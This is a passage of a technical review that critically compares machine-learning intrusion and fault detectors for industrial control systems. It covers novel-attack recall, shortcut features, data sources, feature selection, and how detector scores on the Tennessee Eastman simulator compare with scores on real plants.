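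It is less certain how widely the conclusion applies, because the experiment used one small rig and three supervised detectors from one publication. Kus and colleagues tried to include four other recent detectors, but when they contacted the researchers behind them, they got only one reply, which said that the main author had left the laboratory. They then rebuilt the detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results, even on familiar attacks. These detectors might have done better on novel attacks than the three tested, but the failed reproduction gives little reason to expect it.

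The newer dataset may have flaws, such as the telltale patterns that *Architecture and Security of SCADA Systems* (2020) also reports in earlier gas pipeline data. If it has similar patterns, the detectors may have relied on them as shortcuts, and their poor recall on attacks withheld from training would be partly due to the data.

The experiment also did not include detectors trained only on normal data, which cont

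ains no attacks to withhold. The results therefore support conclusions about supervised detectors, not about machine learning in general.

### Withheld attacks in other industrial data

A test on electrical substation traffic produced similar results. In *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025) used ERENO, a dataset of simulated traffic in the IEC 61850 protocols that substation devices use. They trained detectors on normal traffic and five attack types, then tested them on four others. All the detectors below classified every normal sample correctly.

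| Detector | High-rate flooding | Impersonation, false fault | Impersonation, false normal state | Random replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 85.9% | 0.8% | 99.3% |
| Recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Proposed transformer, first attack packet | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 87.1% |

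The first four detectors caught nearly all of three novel attacks but almost none of the fourth, an impersonation attack. Each detector's average over the four attacks would have been about 71–78%, which is far from its detection rate on any one of them. Overlap with the training data is a likely reason for at least one of the successes, because training left out random replay, in which an attacker resends old messages, but included another kind of replay. Other detectors failed on different attacks. A naive Bayes classifier caught 72.1% of the impersonation attack but no random replay.

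Manzoor and colleagues propose using a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to detect novel attacks. When classifying a packet, it also uses the ten packets before it and provisional labels from simpler classifiers. The researchers trained it on up to 700 artificial attack classes, made by averaging the features of the known attacks. It recognised at least 85.8% of the packets in each novel attack when all ten earlier packets were normal, and at least 94.9% once attack packets began to appear among those ten.

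These are the best results in the comparison, but they are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the number of artificial classes and the mix of training labels based on what worked best in testing, and they tested the number of classes on the supposedly unseen attacks. A stricter experiment would make these choices before testing on a further set of attacks.

*MI²DAS* (Lian and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) varied the withheld attacks more thoroughly. It used Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial internet-of-things traffic with 14 attack types, and treated 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13 of the types as unknown. For each number, it tested every possible combination, including all 3,432 ways of choosing seven types from 14. Its best method for detecting unknown attacks recognised an average of 88.2% of those attacks as unknown.

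However, the 88.2% measures how well the system told unknown attacks from known ones after an earlier layer had separated attacks from normal traffic. An unknown attack that the system mistook for a known one would still have counted as an attack, so the figure doesn't measure whether the system would raise an alarm. The earlier layer trained on normal traffic alone, so all 14 attack types were new to it. In its best configuration, it caught every attack in the test but flagged 9.5% of normal samples. With one decision every 30 seconds, that would mean about 274 false alarms a day. A one-class support vector machine also caught every attack but flagged 41% of normal samples.

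The training data also had to be free of attacks. When Lian and Guerra-Manzanares added one attack sample for every 100 normal ones, the false-positive rate of one configuration rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, although the best configuration's rate rose only to 11.2%. A plant that records its "normal" traffic during an undiscovered intrusion could face this problem.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the method. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) treated half the classes in three industrial datasets as unknown and compared seven methods of recognising them. On an older gas pipeline recording, the methods recognised between 16% and 89% of the unknown samples. On each of the other two datasets, at least three methods recognised more than 99%, so testing only on those two could have made the problem look nearly solved.

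Zhao and colleagues got the 89% result with their own method, which relied on data that a plant might not have. They used a fifth of the unknown samples to choose its settings. The method also picks out the test samples that most clearly look unknown and trains further classifiers on them, so it needs a batch of novel attack traffic. The result therefore does not show how the method would classify the first few packets of an attack.

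*CITADEL* (2026) has the most favourable result, on the narrower task of detecting radio jamming in industrial wireless networks. It detected 97.1% of novel jamming across 15 scenarios withheld from training, validation and calibration, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The training data covered constant, sweeping and pulsed jamming, each with two waveforms and three power levels. All jamming interferes with the radio signal, so a new type probably resembles the known ones more than a false setpoint resembles a device scan.

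### Adapting to a new attack at a new plant

A plant without labelled attacks of its own might try to use another plant's. In *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Wang (2026) tested a way to do this with data from a gas system and a water storage tank. In one task, the labelled training data contained normal traffic and overload attacks from the gas system, while the test data contained normal traffic and false sensor readings from the water tank. The other three tasks used different attacks or took the labelled data from the tank and the test data from the gas system.

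The two systems record different features, so the method first uses principal component analysis to reduce both datasets to the same number of variables. It then groups each system's samples into clusters and pairs each cluster in the new system with the most similar one in the old system. It learns a transformation that brings paired samples closer while keeping the labelled attack and normal samples apart. Finally, it trains a classifier on the transformed data from the old system and applies it to the new one.

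| Training data → test data | Accuracy, Wang's method | Accuracy, best of five ordinary models | F1, Wang's method | F1, best of five ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, overload → water, false readings | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Gas, false readings → water, false parameters | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Water, overload → gas, false readings | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Water, false readings → gas, false parameters | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

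The abstract reports an accuracy gain of up to 49%, but the largest gap in the detailed results is 55 percentage points, between 0.84 for Wang's method and 0.29 for the weakest ordinary model on the same task. The gap to the best ordinary model is a fairer measure, and it is still large at 31 to 34 points. In separate tests on two of the tasks, with ten runs for each setting, adding the clustering step raised accuracy by up to 26%.

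It is harder to tell how much of the improvement concerns novel attacks, because each task changes both the attack and the plant, and a change of plant alone can ruin a detector's performance. In *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, Moore (2026) trained five detectors on ERENO and tested them, without retraining, on data from another substation testbed with broadly similar kinds of attack. The random forest's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Two recurrent networks trained only on normal data fell from about 0.87 and 0.86 to 0.26, and Moore interprets their higher scores on the new data as a sign that they generalise better.

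The scores suggest another explanation, that all five detectors flagged nearly everything. If a share p of the samples are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), whatever model it uses. A window counts as an attack if any message in it does, so longer windows produce a larger p and a higher F1. Moore's random forest and autoencoder, which both score single messages, had exactly the same F1, 0.1414. The two recurrent networks that score windows of ten messages also tied, at 0.2568, and the one that scores windows of five had an F1 of 0.1978.

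Some of the failure may also come from how the comparison was made. The second testbed lacked some of ERENO's features, including eight of the random forest's 21, and Moore filled the gaps with zeros. Even so, the result shows that Wang's ordinary models could have failed only because the system changed. It would help to test a new attack on the same system and, separately, the same attack on a new system.

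Wang's method also depends on data that a plant would not have when a novel attack began. It needs traffic from the new system, though no attack labels, and Wang evaluated it on the same traffic it had adapted to, so that traffic already contained the novel attack. The method might suit an investigator searching recorded traffic for a past attack, but the evaluation does not show that a detector would recognise an attack that began after the detector was adapted.

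False alarms would be another obstacle. Wang doesn't report a false-positive rate, but an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.86 together imply that roughly half the test samples were attacks. If the errors fell equally on attack and normal samples, the method flagged about 16% of normal traffic, or about 460 false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

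## Experiments on the features detectors use

The choice of features can make a detector miss attacks in two ways. Its strongest features may separate attacks from normal traffic only in the recording it trained on, or an attack may change something that none of its features measures. A more powerful model solves neither problem, since it can only combine the features it receives.

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it separates attacks from normal traffic in one dataset for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of internet addresses, which may identify the source of traffic in a fixed network but are unreliable where devices share or change addresses. In the experiment by Kus and colleagues, addresses and function codes set some gas pipeline attacks apart. These features may also be shortcuts if attacks on other plants lack them.

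### Four small models on two unfamiliar networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested how well detectors work on networks they were not trained on. They trained four models small enough to run on cheap devices: a decision tree and three neural networks (feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent). The training data came from Edge-IIoTset, the industrial internet-of-things dataset that Lian and Guerra-Manzanares also used. They then ran the models, without retraining, on two other datasets. Gotham contains traffic from 104 internet-of-things devices, and WUSTL-IIoT comes from a SCADA testbed. Attacks make up 10.6% of the samples in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL-IIoT.

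The three datasets have few fields in common, so the models used only the protocol, the source and destination ports, and four TCP flags, markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. A port number tells the receiving device which program a message is for; Modbus, for example, normally uses port 502. Earlier research had found that the destination port alone could give high accuracy on an office-network dataset, which suggested that exact port numbers were a shortcut. Hakim and colleagues therefore replaced each number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and 49152 or above. This left 16 yes-or-no features.

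The last column below is not in the study but follows from its accuracy, precision and recall figures.

| Model | F1, Edge-IIoTset | F1, Gotham | F1, WUSTL-IIoT | Attack samples flagged, WUSTL-IIoT | Normal samples flagged, WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 97.6% | about 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 74.3% | about 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 72.6% | about 98% |
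| Recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 66.5% | about 99% |

The models scored almost the same on Edge-IIoTset, and those scores did not predict how they would perform on other datasets. On WUSTL-IIoT, the decision tree had a recall of 97.6% but a precision of only 7.2%. These figures imply that, of every 1,000 samples, the tree flagged about 71 of the 73 attacks and about 919 of the 927 normal samples. A detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 0.136, higher than that of any of the four models. The three neural networks did worse than chance, because they flagged a much larger share of normal samples than of attacks.

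The results on Gotham were less extreme but no more usable. The decision tree flagged about 57% of attack samples and 56% of normal ones, which is no better than guessing. The recurrent network, the best of the four, flagged 61% of attack samples and about 34% of normal ones. At one decision every 30 seconds, it would raise nearly 1,000 false alarms a day.

Hakim and colleagues also report results for "balanced" samples and conclude that balancing can reverse which network looks harder. But the scores for those samples imply that attacks made up about 10% of the Gotham samples and 37% of the WUSTL-IIoT samples, not half, so the comparison cannot support that conclusion.

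### Why the port categories failed

To find out what the models relied on, Hakim and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features according to how much each contributed. They applied it to the decision tree and the feed-forward network, using 200 samples from Edge-IIoTset. In both models, the five most important features were all port categories. These accounted for 83% of total importance in the tree and 73% in the network.

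The tree's strongest feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT. A rule that looks for a missing port would have caught almost no attacks on either new network. Hakim and colleagues conclude that coarser categories had moved the shortcut instead of removing it, and the evidence for this feature is strong.

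The difference in port categories is a weaker explanation for the collapse as a whole. The comparison covers only attack traffic, but the main failure on WUSTL-IIoT was that the models flagged nearly all the normal traffic. Explaining that would require knowing how common each port category was in normal traffic too. WUSTL-IIoT also has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those four features with zeros. The flags had contributed little on Edge-IIoTset, but the zeros might still have affected the results, and they acknowledge not testing this separately. The devices, attacks and recording method also differed between the two datasets.

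Some labelled data from the new network helped some of the models. Hakim and colleagues set aside half of a Gotham sample for testing and used up to a quarter of the other half for retraining:

- The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 new samples, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64.
- The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 samples, but fell back to 0.43 with 14,805.
- The feed-forward network rose only from 0.26 to 0.29.
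- The convolutional network did not improve with any amount of new data.

The tree had a slight advantage in this comparison because it trained on the old and new data together, while the neural networks trained further on the new data alone. Even the best result was far below the original 0.97. If a tenth of the 14,805 samples were attacks, the plant would also need about 1,500 labelled attack samples from its own network, which few plants have.

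### Shortcuts in the recording schedule

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, removed groups of features one after another to see which ones a detector depended on. Their data consisted of 3.6 million connections from an internet-of-things testbed, not an industrial plant. In six of the seven attack categories, one machine was the source of 99.5% of the attack connections. The testbed's builders had recorded each category in a separate period, so the date alone was a strong clue to whether a connection was an attack.

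The scores below are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for normal traffic. The boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it.

| Features | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Without addresses | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| Without addresses, ports or protocol fields | 92.6% | 90.6% |
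| Without addresses, ports or protocol fields, but with timestamps | 99.3% | 90.6% |

When Roy and Minu removed the addresses, the scores barely changed, even though one machine had launched most of the attacks. Scores rose only when they also removed the ports and protocol fields. This gain is tentative because the scores varied by six to eight points across the three random splits. It does agree with Hakim and colleagues' finding that ports can mislead a detector.

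The timestamps produced the best score but are useless against future attacks. A decision tree can pick out the days when attacks took place, then use other features to separate the traffic within those days. A linear model gives time a single weight, so it cannot isolate several separate periods, and the timestamps did not change its score.

These splits kept whole recordings out of training, which is stricter than splitting individual connections at random. When Roy and Minu used a random split instead, recall on attacks rose by up to 14 points. But the stricter splits did not remove the timestamp shortcut, so choosing a detector by final score alone would have meant choosing the one with timestamps. The shortcut presumably still worked because the test recordings of each attack came from the same period as the training ones.

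Removing suspect features can also leave a detector with too little information to detect some attacks. One attack category was DNS beaconing, in which an infected device stays in contact with its controller through requests that look like ordinary address lookups. Recall on this category was 27.8% with contextual features such as ports and protocol fields, and zero without them. The remaining features described the size, timing and duration of connections, and apparently none of them distinguished this attack.

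### A detector that measures only change

Even a large attack can be undetectable if the detector lacks the relevant measurement. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* gives a clear example from a change-point detector, which looks for sudden changes in a signal's behaviour. The detector's score for each sensor is a weighted sum of three quantities, none of which depends on the signal's level. They are the first difference, which is the change since the last reading (weight 0.5); the second difference, which is the change in that change (0.3); and the rolling variance, which measures how widely recent readings are spread (0.2).

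Invented readings from a tank show the consequence:

| | Readings (mm) | First differences | Second differences | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 650, 652, 649, 651 | 2, −3, 2 | −5, 5 | 1.25 |
| Constant offset of 40 mm | 690, 692, 689, 691 | 2, −3, 2 | −5, 5 | 1.25 |
| Frozen at 900 mm | 900, 900, 900, 900 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The offset changes every reading but none of the quantities used to compute the detector's score. In Blakely's tests on recorded data from a real sodium loop, the detector's AUC for this kind of disturbance was 0.500, equal to chance, at all four levels of severity. In a live plant, the start of the offset would produce one large difference, but the detector would then score later readings as normal again.

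The frozen sensor gave an even worse AUC, between 0.440 and 0.447. A healthy sensor always has some noise, so the detector scores a frozen one as less suspicious than normal. The AUC probably did not fall further because the detector averages the 30 highest sensor scores at each moment, and many of these would come from sensors that the disturbance did not touch.

Detectors that compare levels did well on the frozen sensor. Principal component analysis had an AUC of 1.000, and an autoencoder had 0.965. But in the tank example in the first section, a detector that measured only the average level missed an abnormal rise, so neither kind of measurement is better in general. The change-point detector had an AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so averaging its results over all the disturbances would have hidden where it failed.

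Blakely found one exception that the scoring rule does not explain. On the Tennessee Eastman simulator, the detector also performed at chance on the offset at the three lower severities, but its AUC fell to 0.445 at the highest severity.

### What labels and averages leave out

Some models cannot use continuous readings. Process mining, for instance, learns which events normally follow one another, so someone must first turn a level of 650 mm into a label such as "medium". This step, called discretisation, discards the differences between readings that share a label. If the label "high" covers every level above 700 mm, a normal reading of 750 mm and a false reading of 950 mm both become "high", and the detector cannot distinguish them.

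*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) comes from an RWTH Aachen University project to model traffic and process data together. It compares three ways of setting the boundaries. Two look for natural groups in the readings, and the third uses quantiles, which put roughly the same number of readings under each label.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
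|---|---|---|---|
| Natural breaks | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| k-means clustering | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Quantiles had the best accuracy and precision, but their recall rounded to zero. With quantiles, the detector hardly ever raised an alarm, which gave it high accuracy because most samples were normal. The other two methods detected only about one attack sample in six, and most of their alarms were false. Lenz and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. They also note that they compared the methods using knowledge of the attacks, which no plant would have when it set its boundaries. A plant might therefore get even worse results.

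Averaging loses information in a similar way. Berge and Li, in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, summarised SWaT's network traffic second by second to align it with the process data. They left out internet addresses because the most common address in a given second would hide a single message from an attacker's machine. This was sensible given the averaging, but it meant the detector could not use an unfamiliar address as evidence of an attack.

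### Traffic, process data or both

Network traffic and process data expose different attacks. *Sherlock* (2025), which presents a power grid dataset, describes a compromised field device that confirms commands but does not carry them out. The traffic looks normal, so only process data can reveal the problem. A new device on the network, however, may show up in traffic before it affects the process.

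Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, measured this difference on recordings from a water distribution testbed. They ran two traffic detectors and two process detectors and scored each by type of attack, using a form of recall designed for time series, on which 1 is best. "Loss of view" means operators can no longer monitor part of the plant, and "manipulation of view" means they receive false information about it.

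| Detector | Data | Whole dataset | Denial of service | Loss of view | Manipulation of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterArrivalTime | Packet timing | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Kitsune | Several traffic features | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| One-class support vector machine | Process data | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| GeCo | Process data | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

GeCo, which learns relationships between process readings in normal operation, was the best detector overall. But the timing detector was much better on denial of service, which floods or blocks communication and so disturbs the intervals between packets. An operator who saw only the timing detector's score for the whole dataset, 0.20, would have had little reason to consider it. These scores do not penalise false alarms, and many attacks had more than one label, so the columns overlap. The scores are better evidence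 that the detectors have different strengths than of how well any of them would perform in a plant.

*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) also shows that process data helps detectors catch attacks on the process. A detector that used only traffic features sometimes raised an alarm early, but in all four attack scenarios its F1 was well below that of detectors with access to process values.

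Packet timing can also change without an attack. In a simulated control network, Lenz, Raab and colleagues compared a wired connection with a wireless one under interference. On one link, the average interval between packets barely changed, from 46.06 to 45.97 milliseconds, but the spread rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A timing detector trained on the wired connection could not distinguish this interference from an attack.

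*ProvICS* (Shibbir and Tosh, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for using several kinds of data. Shibbir and Tosh connected a real controller to a simulated chemical reactor and recorded Modbus traffic, process data and host records, which are logs of the programs, files and connections on each computer. They then trained a separate autoencoder on normal data of each kind. All the detectors in the table had a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

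| Data | Attack events detected, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Process data | 17 |
| Modbus traffic | 22 |
| Host records | 24 |
| All three, scores added together | 32 |

No single source revealed all the attacks, which is unsurprising because they ranged from exploring the network to replacing the controller's program. An intruder who is only exploring has not yet changed the process. In another attack, a malicious program kept driving the reactor into unsafe conditions after the intruder had left, without sending any attack traffic.

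The combined result counts as perfect detection under a lenient rule, however, which treated an event as detected if the detector flagged any one-minute window that overlapped it, however late. A false-positive rate of 1.4% on one-minute windows also means about 20 false alarms a day. When Shibbir and Tosh instead raised an alarm if any one of the three scores exceeded its threshold, and set the thresholds to keep the false-positive rate at 1.3%, the system missed three events. How a plant combines its detectors therefore matters as well as which data it collects. *Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2023) likewise found that combining industrial detectors had great potential in theory but was hard to make work in practice.

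Evidence from SWaT is less conclusive. Berge and Li found that models trained on traffic and process data together generally had higher recall than models trained on either alone. But they used an 80/20 split of a recording less than four hours long and described their results as preliminary.

A plant that can monitor only traffic may still be able to use process data in training. Pordelkhaki (2025), in *A Process-Informed Approach to Network Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control System*, trained detectors on both kinds of data from SWaT, then tested them on traffic alone. The process data helped the model learn which traffic patterns mattered. The best version improved F1 by 21% and precision by 49% over ordinary models. However, the test sets contained equal numbers of attack and normal samples, so precision in a plant would be far lower. The training data also included labelled attacks,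 so the gains may not extend to novel ones. The method cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in the traffic.

### What feature selection can improve

Feature selection automatically chooses a smaller set of features from a longer list. *Multi-population Diversity-guided Genetic Algorithm for Feature Selection in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes three kinds of method. Filter methods rank features before training, usually by how closely each correlates with the attack labels. Embedded methods choose features during training, for example by penalising a model for using too many. Wrapper methods train a detector on many sets of features and keep the set that performs best.

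A smaller feature set makes a detector faster and can make it easier to understand. It may also reduce false alarms, which are a major limit on a detector's usefulness. *BARS* (2026) argues for removing features that vary a lot in normal traffic but do not help to identify attacks, because they only add noise. But refinements to the selection method tend to bring small gains. *nCMD* (2026) improved an earlier filter method by measuring features against normal traffic. Macro-F1 rose by 0.009 to 0.031 on three general network datasets and fell by 0.004 on a fourth.

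Feature selection does not reliably remove shortcuts, because a shortcut predicts well in the data that contains it. If a wrapper method had tested Roy and Minu's boosted trees on their own dataset, it would have kept the timestamps because they raised the score to 99.3%.

Feature selection can discard the feature that a novel attack would change. Suppose a water plant's training attacks all affect tank levels, and none affects acidity. The acidity sensor then has no correlation with the attack labels, so a filter method may drop it, leaving the detector no way to notice an attack on the chemical dosing. Selecting features without using the labels can have the same problem. Blakely needed to limit the number of channels for some detectors, and found that choosing the channels with the highest variance would have left out every channel on the sodium loop that an operator could command. He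 instead chose channels from each group of equipment in turn.

Researchers can also overestimate a detector by choosing its features according to their results on the test data. For example, a researcher might test 100 sets of features, each of which gives a detector a 50% chance of catching any novel attack. In a test with ten such attacks, a detector using any one set has about a 1% chance of catching nine or more. But if the results for different sets are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 100 detectors will do so. A researcher who reported only that detector would claim a detection rate of at least 90% when the true rate was 50%.

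Cross-validation does not prevent this if the researcher first chose the features using the whole dataset, because the test labels influenced the choice. A stricter test would hold back a further set of attack types until all the choices were final, as with Manzoor and colleagues' transformer. Many industrial datasets contain only a handful of attack types, so that set may be too small to give a precise result.

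## The same detectors on a simulator and on a real plant

Few operators would let researchers disturb a real plant, so much of the evidence for learned detectors comes from simulation. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 12% of the methods had been run on real industrial data.

Their study and a later one by Benjamin Blakely of Argonne National Laboratory ran the same methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on real equipment. Because both studies retrained every detector on each process, the results show whether a method's score in simulation predicts its score on a plant, but not whether a detector trained on the simulator would work on real equipment.

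### Thirty methods on ordinary faults

Hartung and colleagues tested 26 deep-learning methods and four simpler ones on ordinary process faults, with no attacker involved. The real data came from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, which has 34 sensors and actuators. The researchers ran it with water, a mixture of butanol and water, and poly(oxymethylene) ethers. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operators' mistakes. The researchers caused the types of fault that did not occur naturally. *NoBOOM*, which published these recordings alongside data from a running BASF process, warns that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data.

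The last column below is the F1 of a detector that flags every sample, calculated from the share of faulty samples in each test set.

| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.86 | 0.91 | not calculated |
| Plant, water | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Plant, butanol and water | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Plant, OME | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

On the plant, the average method did little better than an alarm that is always on, and on the butanol mixture it did worse. This comparison is approximate because Hartung and colleagues scored the overlap between flagged and faulty periods instead of counting samples.

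The simulator may also have been an unusually easy test. A faulty run there counts as faulty from start to finish, so a detector that raises an alarm and never clears it scores well. Hartung and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an untrained recurrent autoencoder had an F1 above 0.93 on the simulator. Part of the gap between the simulator and plant results could therefore come from inflated simulator scores.

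The rest probably comes from the plant itself. Its sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulator's, and its faults developed gradually, often staying within normal variation at first. Automatic control also hid some faults. For example, if a fault starts to lower the pressure, a controller may hold the pressure steady by changing a flow, so the pressure reading looks normal and only the control action reveals the fault. Hartung and colleagues recommend including these control actions among a detector's features.

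The simulator was a poor guide to which method to choose for the plant. According to Hartung and colleagues' supporting information, one recurrent network, LSTM-2S2-P, came 28th of 30 on the simulator, first on both water and butanol, and 28th again on OME. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between F1 on the simulator and average F1 on the plant, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.1, or about −0.1 without the two methods that came last on both.

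The evidence that deep learning outperformed the simpler methods on the plant is fairly weak. Hartung and colleagues conclude that it did, with a best average F1 of 0.624 against 0.562. But 0.624 averages the score of the best deep method on each dataset, while 0.562 is the average for one simple method across all of them. The best single deep method averaged 0.590, which cuts the lead from 0.062 to 0.028. When measured by area under the precision-recall curve instead of F1, the four simple methods had the highest average of the six groups of methods in the study.

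### The same disturbances on two processes

Both the faults and the equipment changed in that comparison, so either change could have caused the fall in scores. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* partly resolves this ambiguity by applying the same disturbance designs to both processes. The real process is the 143-channel sodium test loop. A sodium loop pumps hot liquid sodium through equipment intended for a type of nuclear reactor, but contains no nuclear fuel. Vessels in the Argonne loop run at up to 1,200°F (about 650°C), according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025).

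Blakely trained 11 normal-only detectors on each process, in four families:

- The classical family consists of principal component analysis, the change-point detector, an isolation forest, which scores a sample by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, and Hotelling's T², which measures how far the readings are from their normal average while allowing for correlations.
- The neural family consists of an autoencoder and a recurrent network.
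- The dependency family consists of two detectors that model how channels vary together.
- The causal family consists of three detectors that learn a graph of which channels influence which others.

Each detector had the same settings on both processes. The causal detectors and one dependency detector used only 20 to 30 channels, to limit computation.

Blakely derived nine disturbances from a safety analysis of the plant and described each one by the roles of the instruments involved. A flow oscillation, for example, needs a flow to disturb and a pressure that should respond. The software looks up the instruments that fill those roles on each process. Two disturbances need equipment that the simulator lacks, so only seven run on both.

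There are four severity levels, which depend on the range each channel may occupy. At level 1, the disturbed values vary about as much as values in normal operation. At level 2, they vary more but stay within the range. At level 3, they gather near its limits, and at level 4 they can go beyond them. If a tank's liquid level may lie between 500 and 800 mm, the values at severity level 2 have a standard deviation of 50 mm, a sixth of that range.

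Level 2 is the most useful test of a detector. Level 1 is designed to be hard to distinguish from normal operation, and a much simpler alarm might catch disturbances that cross a limit at levels 3 and 4. The severity scale worked largely as intended on the plant, where nine of the 11 detectors had a higher average AUC at level 4 than at level 1. In the 2025 study by Blakely and colleagues, greater severity made little difference to detection in most scenarios and made some attacks harder to detect.

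### Detection at a 0.1% false-alarm budget

The table gives recall at level 2, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. Each figure is for the detector in each family that did best on that disturbance.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
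| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Several thermocouples moved together | – | 1.00 | – | 0.12 |
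| Sensors frozen at abnormal values | – | 1.00 | – | 0.10 |

On the simulator, the classical family scored 1.00 on six of the seven disturbances, and the neural family scored about 0.9 or better on two. On the plant, the classical family still scored 1.00 on seven of nine, but the neural family exceeded 0.10 on only four. The dependency family's scores fell even more sharply. It scored at least 0.84 on five of the simulator disturbances, but on the plant it caught one perfectly and scored no more than 0.02 on the other eight.

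The neural family did slightly better against setpoint changes on the plant than on the simulator, but the classical family's recall on flow oscillation fell from 1.00 to 0.06. Blakely does not explain the drop. Real flows may already fluctuate enough to mask an added oscillation, but that would need testing.

The classical family looks better than any one of its detectors because its results take the best score from four detectors, compared with only two for the neural family. Operators would not know which disturbance to expect, so they might have to run all four classical detectors. The false alarms could add up to as much as 0.4% of samples, or about 12 a day.

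The neural detectors may also have performed worse because they were not tuned. Blakely chose their design and training settings once and never searched for better ones, while Hartung and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours per method for that search. This could be one reason the two studies disagree about whether neural networks do better than simpler methods on real data.

Every family scored zero on replay on both processes, probably because each replayed reading is a real one from an earlier period and looks normal by itself. In the 2025 study, replay had an average AUC of 0.643, which is better than chance. The two studies used different data and disturbances, but both results can be right because a detector with an AUC above chance may still flag nothing at a strict budget.

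The classical detectors' strong performance was apparently unexpected. Blakely (2026) predicted in planning slides from April, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, that the main detectors would be insensitive to disturbances made of individually acceptable readings, regardless of tuning. That prediction was too pessimistic for the classical family. The April plan included only one of the four classical detectors, leaving out principal component analysis, the isolation forest and Hotelling's T².

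### Plain limit alarms

A limit alarm sounds when a reading crosses a fixed upper or lower limit. It needs no learning, so a learned detector is worth using only if it catches something the limit alarm misses. Blakely tested a limit alarm on the same disturbances at the plant. For this test, he let the values leave their permitted range. In the main comparison, the software had pulled them back inside it.

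The limit alarm never raised a false alarm. It caught nothing at level 2, because level 2 values, by definition, never cross a limit. Across the eight disturbances that affected sensors with limits, its median recall was zero at level 3 and 11% at level 4, because even severe disturbances mostly stayed within the limits. Recall was higher when the disturbance froze sensors at abnormal values, at 67% for level 3 and 83% for level 4.

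A limit alarm on sensors also cannot respond to a changed command to a valve or pump. Running one beside a detector takes few resources, but these results give no reason to rely on it alone. The results might understate how well a good alarm can perform, because the plant had no declared limits for individual channels and Blakely derived them from its recordings. Engineers who know the process might set tighter limits and catch more attacks, probably with some false alarms.

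### Why rankings carry over better than detection rates

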